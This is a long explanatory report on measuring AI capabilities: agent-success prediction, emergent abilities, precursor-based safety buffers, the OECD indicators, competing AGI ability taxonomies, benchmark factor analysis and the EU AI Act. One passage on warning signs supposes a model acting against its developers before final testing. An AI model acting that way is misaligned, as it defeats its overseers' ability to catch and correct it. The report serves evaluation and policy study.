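ADeLe's first version covers only text questions, and its creators acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried a similar idea on coding agents, using their own ratings. A language model rated each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it required, and a formula turned the ratings into a difficulty. Ge and colleagues then estimated the chance of success as

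*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*m* + *s* − *b*))

where *m* is the language model's ability, *s* is the scaffold's contribution and *b* is the task's difficulty.

They tested this on four benchmarks. These are the AUROCs for the two that they also treated as entirely new:

| Information available to the predictor | SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | GSO (making programs faster) |
|---|---|---|
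| Ratings, plus results on other tasks from the same benchmark | 0.743 | 0.778 |
| Ratings, plus results from the other three benchmarks | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Average success rate from the other three benchmarks | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| All the results, including those to be predicted | 0.913 | 0.912 |

These figures aren't comparable with ADeLe's, because a predictor also gets credit for telling strong agents from weak ones. In both cases, though, ratings help on an unfamiliar benchmark but leave much of the variation unexplained.

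The rater also saw each task's correct solution and the tests that check it. On SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark, AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.786 when the rater saw only the problem statement. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a new job usually lacks the solutions that a benchmark's designers have.

Ge and colleagues could predict results very well for a new pairing of a model and a scaffold if they had seen each in other pairings, but not for an entirely new model or scaffold. Their formula also assumes that, on its underlying scale, a scaffold helps every model equally. Naptime violated this assumption by greatly improving GPT-4 Turbo's score while hardly changing GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Ge and colleagues expect the assumption to become less reliable as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

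### Why progress can look sudden

All these predictions require some results from the model itself. Developers also want to predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, which is harder, partly because steady progress can look sudden. For example, if a task has *n* steps that must all be right, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*.

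| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

As accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, the model goes from almost never completing the longer task to completing it most of the time. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see almost no improvement for a long time and then a jump.

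Researchers argued about such jumps in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. The paper collected many tasks on which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models' scores.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often created the jump. In one large collection of tasks, over 92% of the apparent cases came from two rules that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When GPT-3 models got partial credit for arithmetic, their improvement looked smooth.

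This explains many of the jumps but doesn't make them harmless. A model that usually fails at step 40 is of little use to someone who needs all 50 steps completed, but its successor may suddenly be very useful. Testers can anticipate such a jump from partial credit only if they know how partial credit relates to success on the whole task, which requires knowing how many steps there are and whether the model can recover from mistakes.

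Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards rating tasks by difficulty and tracking the hardest ones models can complete. Romero and colleagues cite METR's finding that AI agents' time horizons were doubling about every seven months. They add that success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, much as it does when ADeLe's demand levels rise.

Such a curve can turn a steady rise in ability into a jump in a test score. Suppose every question on a test has demand level 5 and *k* is 1. As a model's ability rises one level at a time from 2 to 8, its score goes 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%. The two middle steps add 23 points each, while the first adds seven. The score would rise more evenly on a test with questions at many demand levels.

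ADeLe could in principle support such forecasts on 18 scales, but there is little evidence so far. Zhou and colleagues found that the largest model in each of two families was only slightly more capable than the next largest. The families had five and four models, too few to establish a trend. A difficulty scale also could not predict a jump in performance that comes from better elicitation, such as GPT-4 Turbo's with Naptime.

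### Do warning signs come first?

Companies' safety frameworks try to handle this uncertainty by testing for precursor capabilities, which are weaker skills that should appear before a dangerous one. If a model lacks the precursor, the developer assumes scaling can safely continue until the next test. If the precursor appears, the developer stops scaling until it has stronger protections. Barnett and Thiergart note that early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks discussed this safety buffer explicitly, while OpenAI's relied on it implicitly.

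The buffer works only if the gap between the two skills is larger than the progress a model makes between tests. Suppose the warning sign is a 50% success rate on a 10-step task, and the danger is a 50% success rate on a 50-step task. A model must get each step right 93.3% of the time to reach the first level and 98.6% to reach the second, so its error rate per step has to fall to about a fifth. If each new model halves the error rate, this takes more than two generations, and the developer has time to act. If one new model cuts the error rate to a tenth, it can be past the dangerous level when the previous model was still below the warning level.

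Barnett and Thiergart's deeper objection in *Declare and Justify* is that the precursor may not appear before the dangerous skill. They accept that some sequences are predictable. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they see no reliable way to show that a dangerous skill requires a particular weaker one. A single improvement, such as a better training method or a new scaffold, might also produce both at once.

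Testers can also miss a precursor for the same reasons they miss dangerous capabilities. Forecasts that track only computing power can fail because they overlook better data or algorithms. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify all these assumptions, and to halt development when the justification is inadequate.

Taken strictly, this would stop most frontier development, because they think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions. Their objections show that a warning could fail to come, but not how often that would happen. Testing more often and choosing easier warning tasks would both widen the buffer, but would also cause more false alarms.

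A missed warning matters most if the model itself might act against its developers, because it could do harm before the final tests. If the risk is that people will misuse the model, testers can still find the capability once the model is finished and keep the model from the public, as long as nobody has stolen it.

Barnett and Thiergart observed in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of forecasting capabilities. Developers could start to build one by publishing a forecast of each new model's scores before they train it, including scores on their warning tasks.

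## The OECD's search for one list of AI capabilities

Governments that rely on companies' forecasts and test reports learn only what the companies choose to tell them. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments measure AI themselves. Officials would first have to decide which capabilities to follow. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has been working since 2020 on a list they could use.

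### What monitoring would take

Facial recognition and deepfakes caught governments unprepared, although researchers had been developing the technology for well over a decade. Governments use regular figures such as inflation to manage the economy, but for AI they mostly called experts together when a problem arose, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow.

They use "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and "monitoring" to mean repeating a measurement over time. A government that tests AI once can find out how good the AI is at attacking software. If the government also tests how well AI defends software, and repeats both tests, it can see which ability is improving faster.

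Whittlestone and Clark's main example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The following year, NIST examined more than a hundred systems and found large differences between groups. Because companies keep updating their products, Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously.

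This would take technical staff inside government, datasets and search tools that the government controls, and money to create tests where none exist. Whittlestone and Clark advised starting with small projects that meet a clear policy need, since a measurement office could otherwise produce figures that nobody uses. They also suggested tracking computing power, data and funding, which can sometimes give earlier warning than test scores.

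Some capabilities are expensive to test. Robotics experiments need physical space, the robots break, and results from different laboratories are hard to compare. Amazon held a yearly contest for robots that pick items off shelves and put them away, but ended it after three years, apparently because progress was slower than it had hoped.

Governments can do much more testing now than in 2021. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, 11 jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or a similar body that tests models. CAISI, the American one, has voluntary testing agreements with five companies, and some of the agreements cover models before release. Whittlestone and Clark had expected governments to test only what an ordinary customer could buy.

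With better access, officials still need to know what to look for. Whittlestone and Clark planned to track progress with benchmarks that researchers already used, such as ImageNet for recognising pictures, but this would miss progress on capabilities that have no benchmark. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls on governments to make companies report what their models can do, and warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

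### Why no existing list was enough

The OECD runs a project called AI and the Future of Skills to work out which human abilities will be too difficult for machines over the next few decades and what schools should teach as a result. Before a workshop in October 2020, the team hoped to find one comprehensive taxonomy and link it to suitable tests. Elliott, who manages the project, recalls in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities* (2021) that this seemed realistic because psychologists had produced so many taxonomies.

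Hernández-Orallo reviewed candidate lists of capabilities in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* (2021). The best known from psychology is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which researchers built by finding which human test scores rise and fall together. It has one general factor at the top, ten broad abilities such as short-term memory and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those. However, abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines.

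Human tests also leave out abilities that nearly every adult has. An accountancy exam doesn't check whether candidates know that a dropped cup will fall, because the examiners can assume they do. Elliott explains that testers can't make the same assumptions about AI, so they have to test common sense and other abilities that human exams usually omit.

Lists of occupational skills are closer to what governments want to know. O*NET, the American system, has more than 1,000 job titles, and ESCO, its European counterpart, covers about 3,000 occupations and 13,500 skills. But jobs change with the economy, and an AI's success at one task doesn't reliably predict its success at another. Computers surpassed people at chess in the late 1990s but took another 20 years to match them at Go, and the methods that worked were completely different.

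AI researchers had no standard list of their own. They divided their field into areas such as planning, learning and recognition, which were closely tied to the techniques of the time.

The experts at the workshop persuaded the OECD to combine several approaches. One reason was that testers need to examine both separate abilities and whole tasks, since a system can have every ability a job requires and still fail to use them together. For language, Elliott suggested a range of tests:

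- a vocabulary test;
- a test of working out what a pronoun refers to;
- a reading task from PISA, the OECD's exam for 15-year-olds;
- a practical exam lasting several hours, in which trainee manufacturing technicians discuss their work.

Hernández-Orallo offered a list of 14 abilities that he and his colleague Karina Vold had drawn from human psychology, animal research and AI. It includes memory, navigation, planning, logical reasoning, communication, and understanding other minds. They treated two abilities as separate if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other. The list therefore didn't depend on which abilities go together in people or on which techniques AI researchers were using.

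Deciding what is conceivable still takes judgement. Applied strictly, the rule would also split abilities almost endlessly, since a model can be able to add but not multiply. Hernández-Orallo and Vold stopped at a number they considered manageable. Hernández-Orallo also thought it impractical to write tests that each measure a single ability, and proposed linking every test to several. ADeLe, which he later helped create, similarly rates each question on 18 scales.

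### Nine scales and their ratings

In June 2025 the OECD published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine scales with five levels each. On each scale, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can do everything people can do in that area. About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them.

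The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for the best systems of November 2024:

| Scale | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models, and social robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Specialised programs for tasks such as planning deliveries |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a program that found surprising strategies in board games |
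| Metacognition (judging one's own knowledge) and critical thinking | 2 | Language models and agents |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factory settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and factory automation |

No single system had all these abilities. Language models were typically at level 2 for creativity. *From PISA to AI* (2025), an article by the OECD team, put them at level 1 for problem solving because they made things up and failed unpredictably.

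The evidence varied by scale. For vision, the experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, only three were at level 4 and none was at level 5, so the experts chose level 3 as the highest with reliable performance. They also surveyed computer scientists and asked ChatGPT about 32 component skills. Creativity had no comprehensive benchmark, so the experts relied on examples. For knowledge and memory, they mainly considered what each system's design made possible.

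The OECD is also inconsistent about what a system must do to reach a level. Its overview requires a system to meet "most aspects" of the level's description, while its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) refers to "all aspects". The difference could change a rating. For example, the experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language, and gave them a 3 because they met most of that level's description despite weak reasoning and a tendency to invent facts.

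### The language scale from bottom to top

The language scale combines six things: command of meaning and style, forms of communication such as text and speech, number of languages, knowledge, reasoning, and learning. This is a shortened version of the OECD's descriptions:

| Level | What the system can do | How it improves | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match keywords in written text, in one language | People write new rules | Keyword search |
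| 2 | Produce grammatical sentences and solve basic problems in the major languages | Developers retrain it and may have to redesign it | Analysing grammar |
| 3 | Get meanings right, reason to some extent and use many languages | Developers fine-tune it | Marking essays |
| 4 | Understand context, analyse complex subjects, and use some languages with little written material | It keeps learning, without major redesign between versions | Conversation |
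| 5 | Handle humour and tone, and think critically about events as they happen | It learns throughout its life and can pick up any language from a little data | Describing a video |

Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was at the low end of level 2. ChatGPT was at level 3, although it was built for conversation, the typical task of level 4. Before the OECD finalised its ratings, Gemini 1.5 had picked up enough Kalamang to translate into it, which is part of the level 5 ability to pick up any language. An official who saw only the level 3 rating might have assumed that no system could do this. Six separate ratings would have been more informative, though harder to read.

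The scales also overlap. Language models' tendency to invent facts affects several scales, but the experts disagreed about how hard it would be to fix. The solution is at level 5 on the knowledge scale, whereas critical evaluation of one's knowledge is at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD accepts that it may need to make the scales consistent.

### Since June 2025

The OECD launched an online repository alongside the indicators so that researchers could submit tests for any of the nine scales. OECD experts review each submission before using it in an update. The *OECD programme on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills* describes the goal as a comprehensive collection of validated tests, arranged by scale and level.

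The first update of the ratings was due in early 2026. The OECD also planned to begin monthly surveys of experts that year and to hold a workshop on which levels most need new tests. It expected to start developing those tests in 2027. Futurium's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still listed keeping the indicators up to date as one of the team's two priorities for 2026.

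The OECD's main new publication is about jobs. In April 2026, at a conference session called *AI’s Implications for work* (2026), the OECD introduced a database that links the indicators to occupations. In May it published a measure of how far AI's abilities fall short of what each occupation requires. In June its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page featured this measure but showed no revised ratings.

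Office and administrative jobs had the smallest gap, followed by production, food preparation and sales, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD does not present the measure as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices. A total across nine scales can hide a single missing ability. For example, a kitchen job may require little on most scales, but a robot that can't handle soft food in a crowded kitchen can't do the job.

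### How useful the indicators are for monitoring

An official can understand the levels without knowing how any benchmark works. The OECD team gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.893 on a knowledge test called MMLU-Pro. A labour ministry can learn very little from that score. The scales also cover robots and social skills, which most tests of language models don't measure. Because human abilities change slowly, the OECD expects the scales to remain useful as AI improves.

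The ratings go out of date much faster. The OECD finalised them in November 2024 and published them seven months later, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4. The OECD left newer reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 for the next edition. METR had found that the time horizons of AI agents doubled every seven months. If that continued, they grew about twelvefold between November 2024 and December 2026. Problem solving is probably the most outdated rating. GPT-5 scored about 97% on Kirtane and colleagues' high-school mathematics problems, which is hard to reconcile with placing language models at level 1.

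The OECD acknowledges that suitable tests do not yet exist for many abilities, especially social interaction and creativity, and that experts had to estimate the higher levels without solid measurements. A level with no test is of little use as a warning, because officials can't tell from test results when a system has reached it.

The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Level 5 for vision means seeing as well as most people do, while level 5 for creativity means matching world-class artists and inventors, with ordinary human creativity at level 4. The same rating on both scales therefore doesn't mean that AI is equally close to an average person in both. The world-population baseline that Romero and colleagues worked out for ADeLe's scales is one possible remedy.

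The indicators are much less suited to tracking dangerous capabilities. They have no scale for hacking or biological weapons. A system must also perform reliably to reach a level, but an attacker who can keep trying after many failures may not need a reliable system.

The OECD suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible definition of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the full range of human abilities). It also suggests weighing claims about the risks of such AI against the ratings. But serious risks can arise well before AI reaches level 5 on every scale, as Anthropic's findings about Claude Fable 5 and biological weapons showed. A model can help someone develop such a weapon without having human-level vision or robotic hands.

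Monthly surveys could make the ratings more current, because experts can give an opinion on a new model within weeks of its release. The OECD could make these opinions easier to check by publishing the date of each rating, the evidence behind it, and how much the experts disagreed.

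## Three lists of mental abilities, from Google DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety and Fudan University

The OECD wrote its scales for officials, but between October 2025 and July 2026, three groups of AI researchers published lists of their own, all based on research into the human mind. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, led work on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google DeepMind proposed a way to compare AI systems with people, and researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai wanted to know which abilities their field was studying. The three lists overlap, but they divide mental abilities differently, so the same failure can look like a different weakness depending on the list.

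### Ten domains and one total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI with at least the range and level of mental skill of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they turned to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which the OECD project had also considered. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and formed ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points out of 100:

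| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks a model must solve but don't fix a set of questions, so anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but it also means two graders can reach different totals.

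The total also depends on how the list groups abilities. The 16-ability version of the theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined them too and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 61. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory supplies the domains, but researchers still choose how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the domains and how to add them up. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps only five domains and gives half the total to sensing and movement, so a language model with no body could score at most 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, leave out motor skills and touch.

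"A Definition of AGI" accepts that other weightings would be reasonable and that its list is not exhaustive. It also warns that the total can mislead, since a model that can't store any new memories could still score 90. It recommends publishing the scores for all ten domains and doesn't offer the total as a forecast of which jobs AI will automate.

### Ten faculties compared with a sample of people

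*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and self-control. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

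To measure an AI system against the list, testers would first give it private tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would calculate the share of those people the system outperforms, without combining the results into an overall score.

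The paper illustrates this with three invented systems because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties. Google therefore offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

Burnell and colleagues call the list a starting point. They leave out response speed, which makes up a tenth of the Center for AI Safety's total, because it depends partly on hardware. They also treat a system's tendencies, such as risk-taking, as a separate subject.

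The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as a very long prompt that makes up for missing long-term memory, or a web search that makes up for unreliable recall. Google DeepMind would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although Burnell and colleagues note that a system that looks up historical facts isn't showing its memory. A model that keeps good notes in files might therefore do badly on memory under Hendrycks and colleagues' approach and well under Google DeepMind's. The result with tools is more useful for judging danger, because an attacker will use them.

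### Fourteen domains in three layers

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, began with abilities that recur in psychology and neuroscience textbooks. Ten research assistants then searched 50 years of research for definitions and ways of testing them. The team merged overlapping abilities, dropped those with no counterpart in a model's behaviour, such as fine motor control, and ended up with 91 subskills in 14 domains:

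- **Primitive:** perception, attention, memory.
- **Constructed:** the meaning of language, the use of language in context, reasoning, emotion, theory of mind (working out what others believe and want).
- **Integrative:** metacognition, social reasoning, planning and decision-making, creativity, cultural competence, moral reasoning.

An ability's layer depends on how early people develop it and on which other abilities it supports. Fang and colleagues say that the layers are hypotheses and that the list is neither a benchmark nor a description of how language models work inside. Some subskills still fit people better than machines, such as converting physical signals into "neural activity".

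| | Center for AI Safety | Google DeepMind | Fudan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | One theory built from human test scores | Several fields that study the mind | Textbooks and 50 years of research |
| Size | 10 domains | 10 faculties | 14 domains, 91 subskills |
| How to place a model | Grade it on described tasks and add up the points | Find the share of people it outperforms on each faculty | No scoring method; the team sorted research papers |
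| Results in the paper | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Three invented systems | 15,934 papers |
| Main disclaimer | The total can hide a serious weakness | Tests of faculties cannot replace tests of the whole job | The links between abilities are unproven |

### Planning a week in the laboratory

Suppose a model has to plan a week of laboratory work. Cells must grow for 48 hours before the next step, two experiments need the same machine, and a delivery arrives on Wednesday. The model also has to follow the plan through the week and change it if the cells die. The three lists put the parts of this job in different places:

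| Part of the job | Center for AI Safety | Google DeepMind | Fudan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the steps in order | On-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions | Planning and decision-making |
| Keeping track of times while working out the schedule | Working memory | Executive functions | Memory |
| Remembering to move the cells on Thursday | Closest match: storing long-term memories | Memory | Memory |
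| Knowing the laboratory procedure | Mostly outside the list | Memory | No clear place |
| Changing the plan when the cells die | No clear place | Executive functions and metacognition | Planning and decision-making |

Planning is worth only one point out of 100 in the Center for AI Safety's total. The example task is to plan a 14-day trip to three cities with a limited choice of flights, and GPT-5 earned the full point. The task tests making a schedule but not carrying it out. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories, so it might lose track of an experiment lasting several days unless it kept notes.

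On Fudan's list, planning has 14 subskills, including anticipating obstacles, carrying out the plan and revising it. A model that wrote a good timetable but ignored the dead cells would pass some of these and fail others. Google DeepMind includes scientific knowledge under memory, but Fudan's memory domain has no subskill for factual knowledge, so a failure caused by ignorance of cell culture would be hard to classify on Fudan's list.

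### The abilities that almost nobody studies

Fang and colleagues used their list to see what researchers had studied. They screened 31,505 papers from four leading AI conferences held between 2023 and 2025 and kept 15,934 that focused on language models. Three language models labelled each paper with the domains it studied, and a fourth settled cases where they disagreed too much. A paper could count towards several domains.

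| Domain | Share of papers that studied it directly | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of language | 22.3% | 3,551 |
| Reasoning | 21.3% | 3,388 |
| Planning and decision-making | 13.5% | 2,149 |
| Perception | 12.3% | 1,954 |
| Social reasoning | 1.8% | 281 |
| Emotion | 1.0% | 162 |
| Theory of mind | 0.7% | 114 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.6% | 100 |
| Cultural competence | 0.6% | 95 |
| Creativity | 0.5% | 75 |

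The other four domains had between 3.0% and 5.7% each. Coverage could also be narrow within a domain. All 100 papers on moral reasoning looked at how models judge a situation, but only 11 looked at whether a model acts on its judgement under pressure.

A few wrong labels couldn't explain the gap between 3,551 papers and 75, but the exact figures for the rare domains are uncertain. Two experts checked a sample of 50 papers, which probably included none on moral reasoning. The survey also leaves out psychology journals and companies' own tests. Because the list has no domain for hacking or biology, the survey can't show whether researchers are neglecting those subjects.

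### Do human categories fit machines?

Psychologists have refined the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities over decades, and most of the main intelligence tests now follow it. An AI company also can't change the theory's categories to make its own model look better.

But these categories come from differences among people. If nearly everyone can do something equally well, such as recognising a cup, scores hardly vary, so researchers can't use them to identify a separate ability. A machine can also have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. Fang and colleagues call it "ability inversion" when a model does well at advanced reasoning but fails at counting. They hope their layers will help explain such cases, but the cases also give reason to doubt that a model's advanced abilities depend on the same basic abilities as a person's.

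In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tested whether the human categories apply to language models. Kearns reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they sorted the tests on a public leaderboard into categories from the theory, such as reasoning and mathematical knowledge, and checked whether the scores of 591 models fitted those categories. They couldn't get an acceptable fit, and the scores fitted better with one general ability plus a second that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. This is evidence against the human categories, but it isn't decisive, because the leaderboard's tests weren't designed to separate them.

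Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind partly answer this by saying that their list covers what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. Testers can use such a list as a checklist for testing memory or social skills, even if machines' abilities aren't divided that way. But in that case, they can't assume that a model that passes one memory test will pass the others.

### Categories from models' own scores

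The rival approach is to derive the categories from how models' scores vary together, using factor analysis, the method that produced the human theory. In the simplest version, a model's standardised score on benchmark *i* is

*sᵢ* = *λᵢg* + *eᵢ*

Here *g* is the model's general ability, *λᵢ* is how strongly the benchmark reflects it, and *eᵢ* is everything specific to that benchmark. Two benchmarks with *λ* values of 0.9 and 0.8 should then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the real correlation is 0.95, the benchmarks share something besides *g*, and researchers add a second factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive, so a factor need not resemble a human ability.

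*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of this kind. Its first author later led the work on Google DeepMind's list. The team extracted three factors from 29 models' scores on 27 tasks and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Together, the factors explained 82% of the variation in scores. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which suggests that these are separate abilities. However, the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, and the team warned that a different set of tasks could give different factors.

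Later studies used more models and often found that one factor dominates:

- Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks. In a standard analysis with five factors, the largest accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, which explained 75% of the variation. Its authors conclude that many benchmarks measure the same thing.
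- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, also found one factor, using 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half the variation in it.

One dominant factor doesn't prove that models have only one ability. If researchers tested children aged five to fifteen on reading, running and arithmetic, the older children would do better at all three, and the scores would suggest a single ability. Newer and larger models also tend to do better at everything.

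The number of factors also depends on the method. Zhu cites a study that found eight factors in 60 models' scores, and attributes such differences partly to the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. In Kearns's study, the dominant factor split into two of similar size when he assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. He had expected that allowing for model size would remove the dominant factor, but changing the curve alone had nearly the same effect.

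Even two reasonable tests on the same data can give conflicting results. Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work, and they didn't form a factor of their own. Yet three factors predicted a model's score on a withheld work benchmark slightly better than one did. One factor did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees.

Factor analysis of models also has the same limitation as the human theory, because it can't detect an ability on which all the models score alike. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a study also scored zero, no factor for this ability would appear, even though it matters a great deal. Someone who knows that people store long-term memories would think to test for it. Human categories are therefore better for finding gaps in testing. To spot benchmarks that duplicate one another, it is better to use factors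 from models' scores.

### From abilities to a dangerous task

Neither kind of list shows directly whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, and say that either could arrive before or after it. Pandemic AI can design and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The general knowledge domain in their list covers what most educated people have learned, but making a pathogen takes specialist knowledge.

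Comparing a model with ordinary adults doesn't solve this, because most of them would do very badly on the Virology Capabilities Test. A model could outperform 99% of them and still be weaker or stronger than a virologist. Google DeepMind's list does include deception and persuasion, which Burnell and colleagues say could be harmful in some contexts. A high score on either would be a good reason to investigate further, but a network attack also takes knowledge of software flaws, planning and suitable tools.

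Testers would need to know how much of each ability a particular attack requires, much as ADeLe rates the demands of each question. They would also need to know when one ability can make up for another. For example, a model with no long-term memory might still carry out a long attack by keeping notes. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet established how the ten faculties relate to real-world performance.

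Even if a general factor explains 75% of the variation in scores on a typical benchmark, predictions from it will typically be off by about half the standard deviation of models' scores, because √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. The factor may miss a dangerous skill, especially if a developer has trained the model on biology or hacking.

### Could a list ever be complete?

Burnell and colleagues think it is impossible to list every type of problem people can solve. AI systems also have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with laser pulses, and the researchers expect more to appear. A list based on human abilities will omit these until someone notices them.

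New uses also create new things to measure. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) describe a testing system at the software company EPAM whose list of measures grows with every application. Testing a chatbot adds measures of how well a model cites documents, and testing an office assistant adds measures of what it changes in other systems. This suits a company choosing a model for a known job, but new applications can always make the list longer.

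Even with a complete list of abilities, testing each one separately would leave their combinations untested. Fudan's 91 subskills form 4,095 pairs and 121,485 groups of three. Testers can't try every combination, so they have to choose the ones that matter.

That choice is easier for a single harm. Experts can list the known ways to cause it and the steps each one requires, and check which steps have no test. They may miss one of the ways, but they can add it when someone finds it, without first deciding how many abilities a mind has.

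## The EU AI Act: regulating by capability without an agreed list

The European Union has had to regulate AI by capability before researchers agreed on a list of capabilities. Under its AI Act, which became law in 2024, companies face the heaviest duties for models with "high-impact capabilities". Officials need a way to identify these models, and the main shortcut is the amount of computation used in training. Two studies published in 2025 by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, show how officials could use test results instead.

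### Which models the Act covers

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. According to one of the law's explanatory notes, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose.

The EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act's *Article 51* (2024) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

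A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over, though it might be barely more capable. The estimate also leaves out the quality of the training data and any capability added later by better prompting and tools.

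The Commission can also decide that a model belongs in this class. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data and computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, and its number of users. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold and add benchmarks as technology improves.

Because the definition compares each model with the most advanced ones, a model can leave the class without changing. This comparison makes sense for a law about the frontier, but a model keeps its dangerous skills when a better one comes out. Claude Opus 4 could fall well behind the leading models and still be able to give whatever help with biological weapons Anthropic could not rule out in 2025.

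### Many scores in one number

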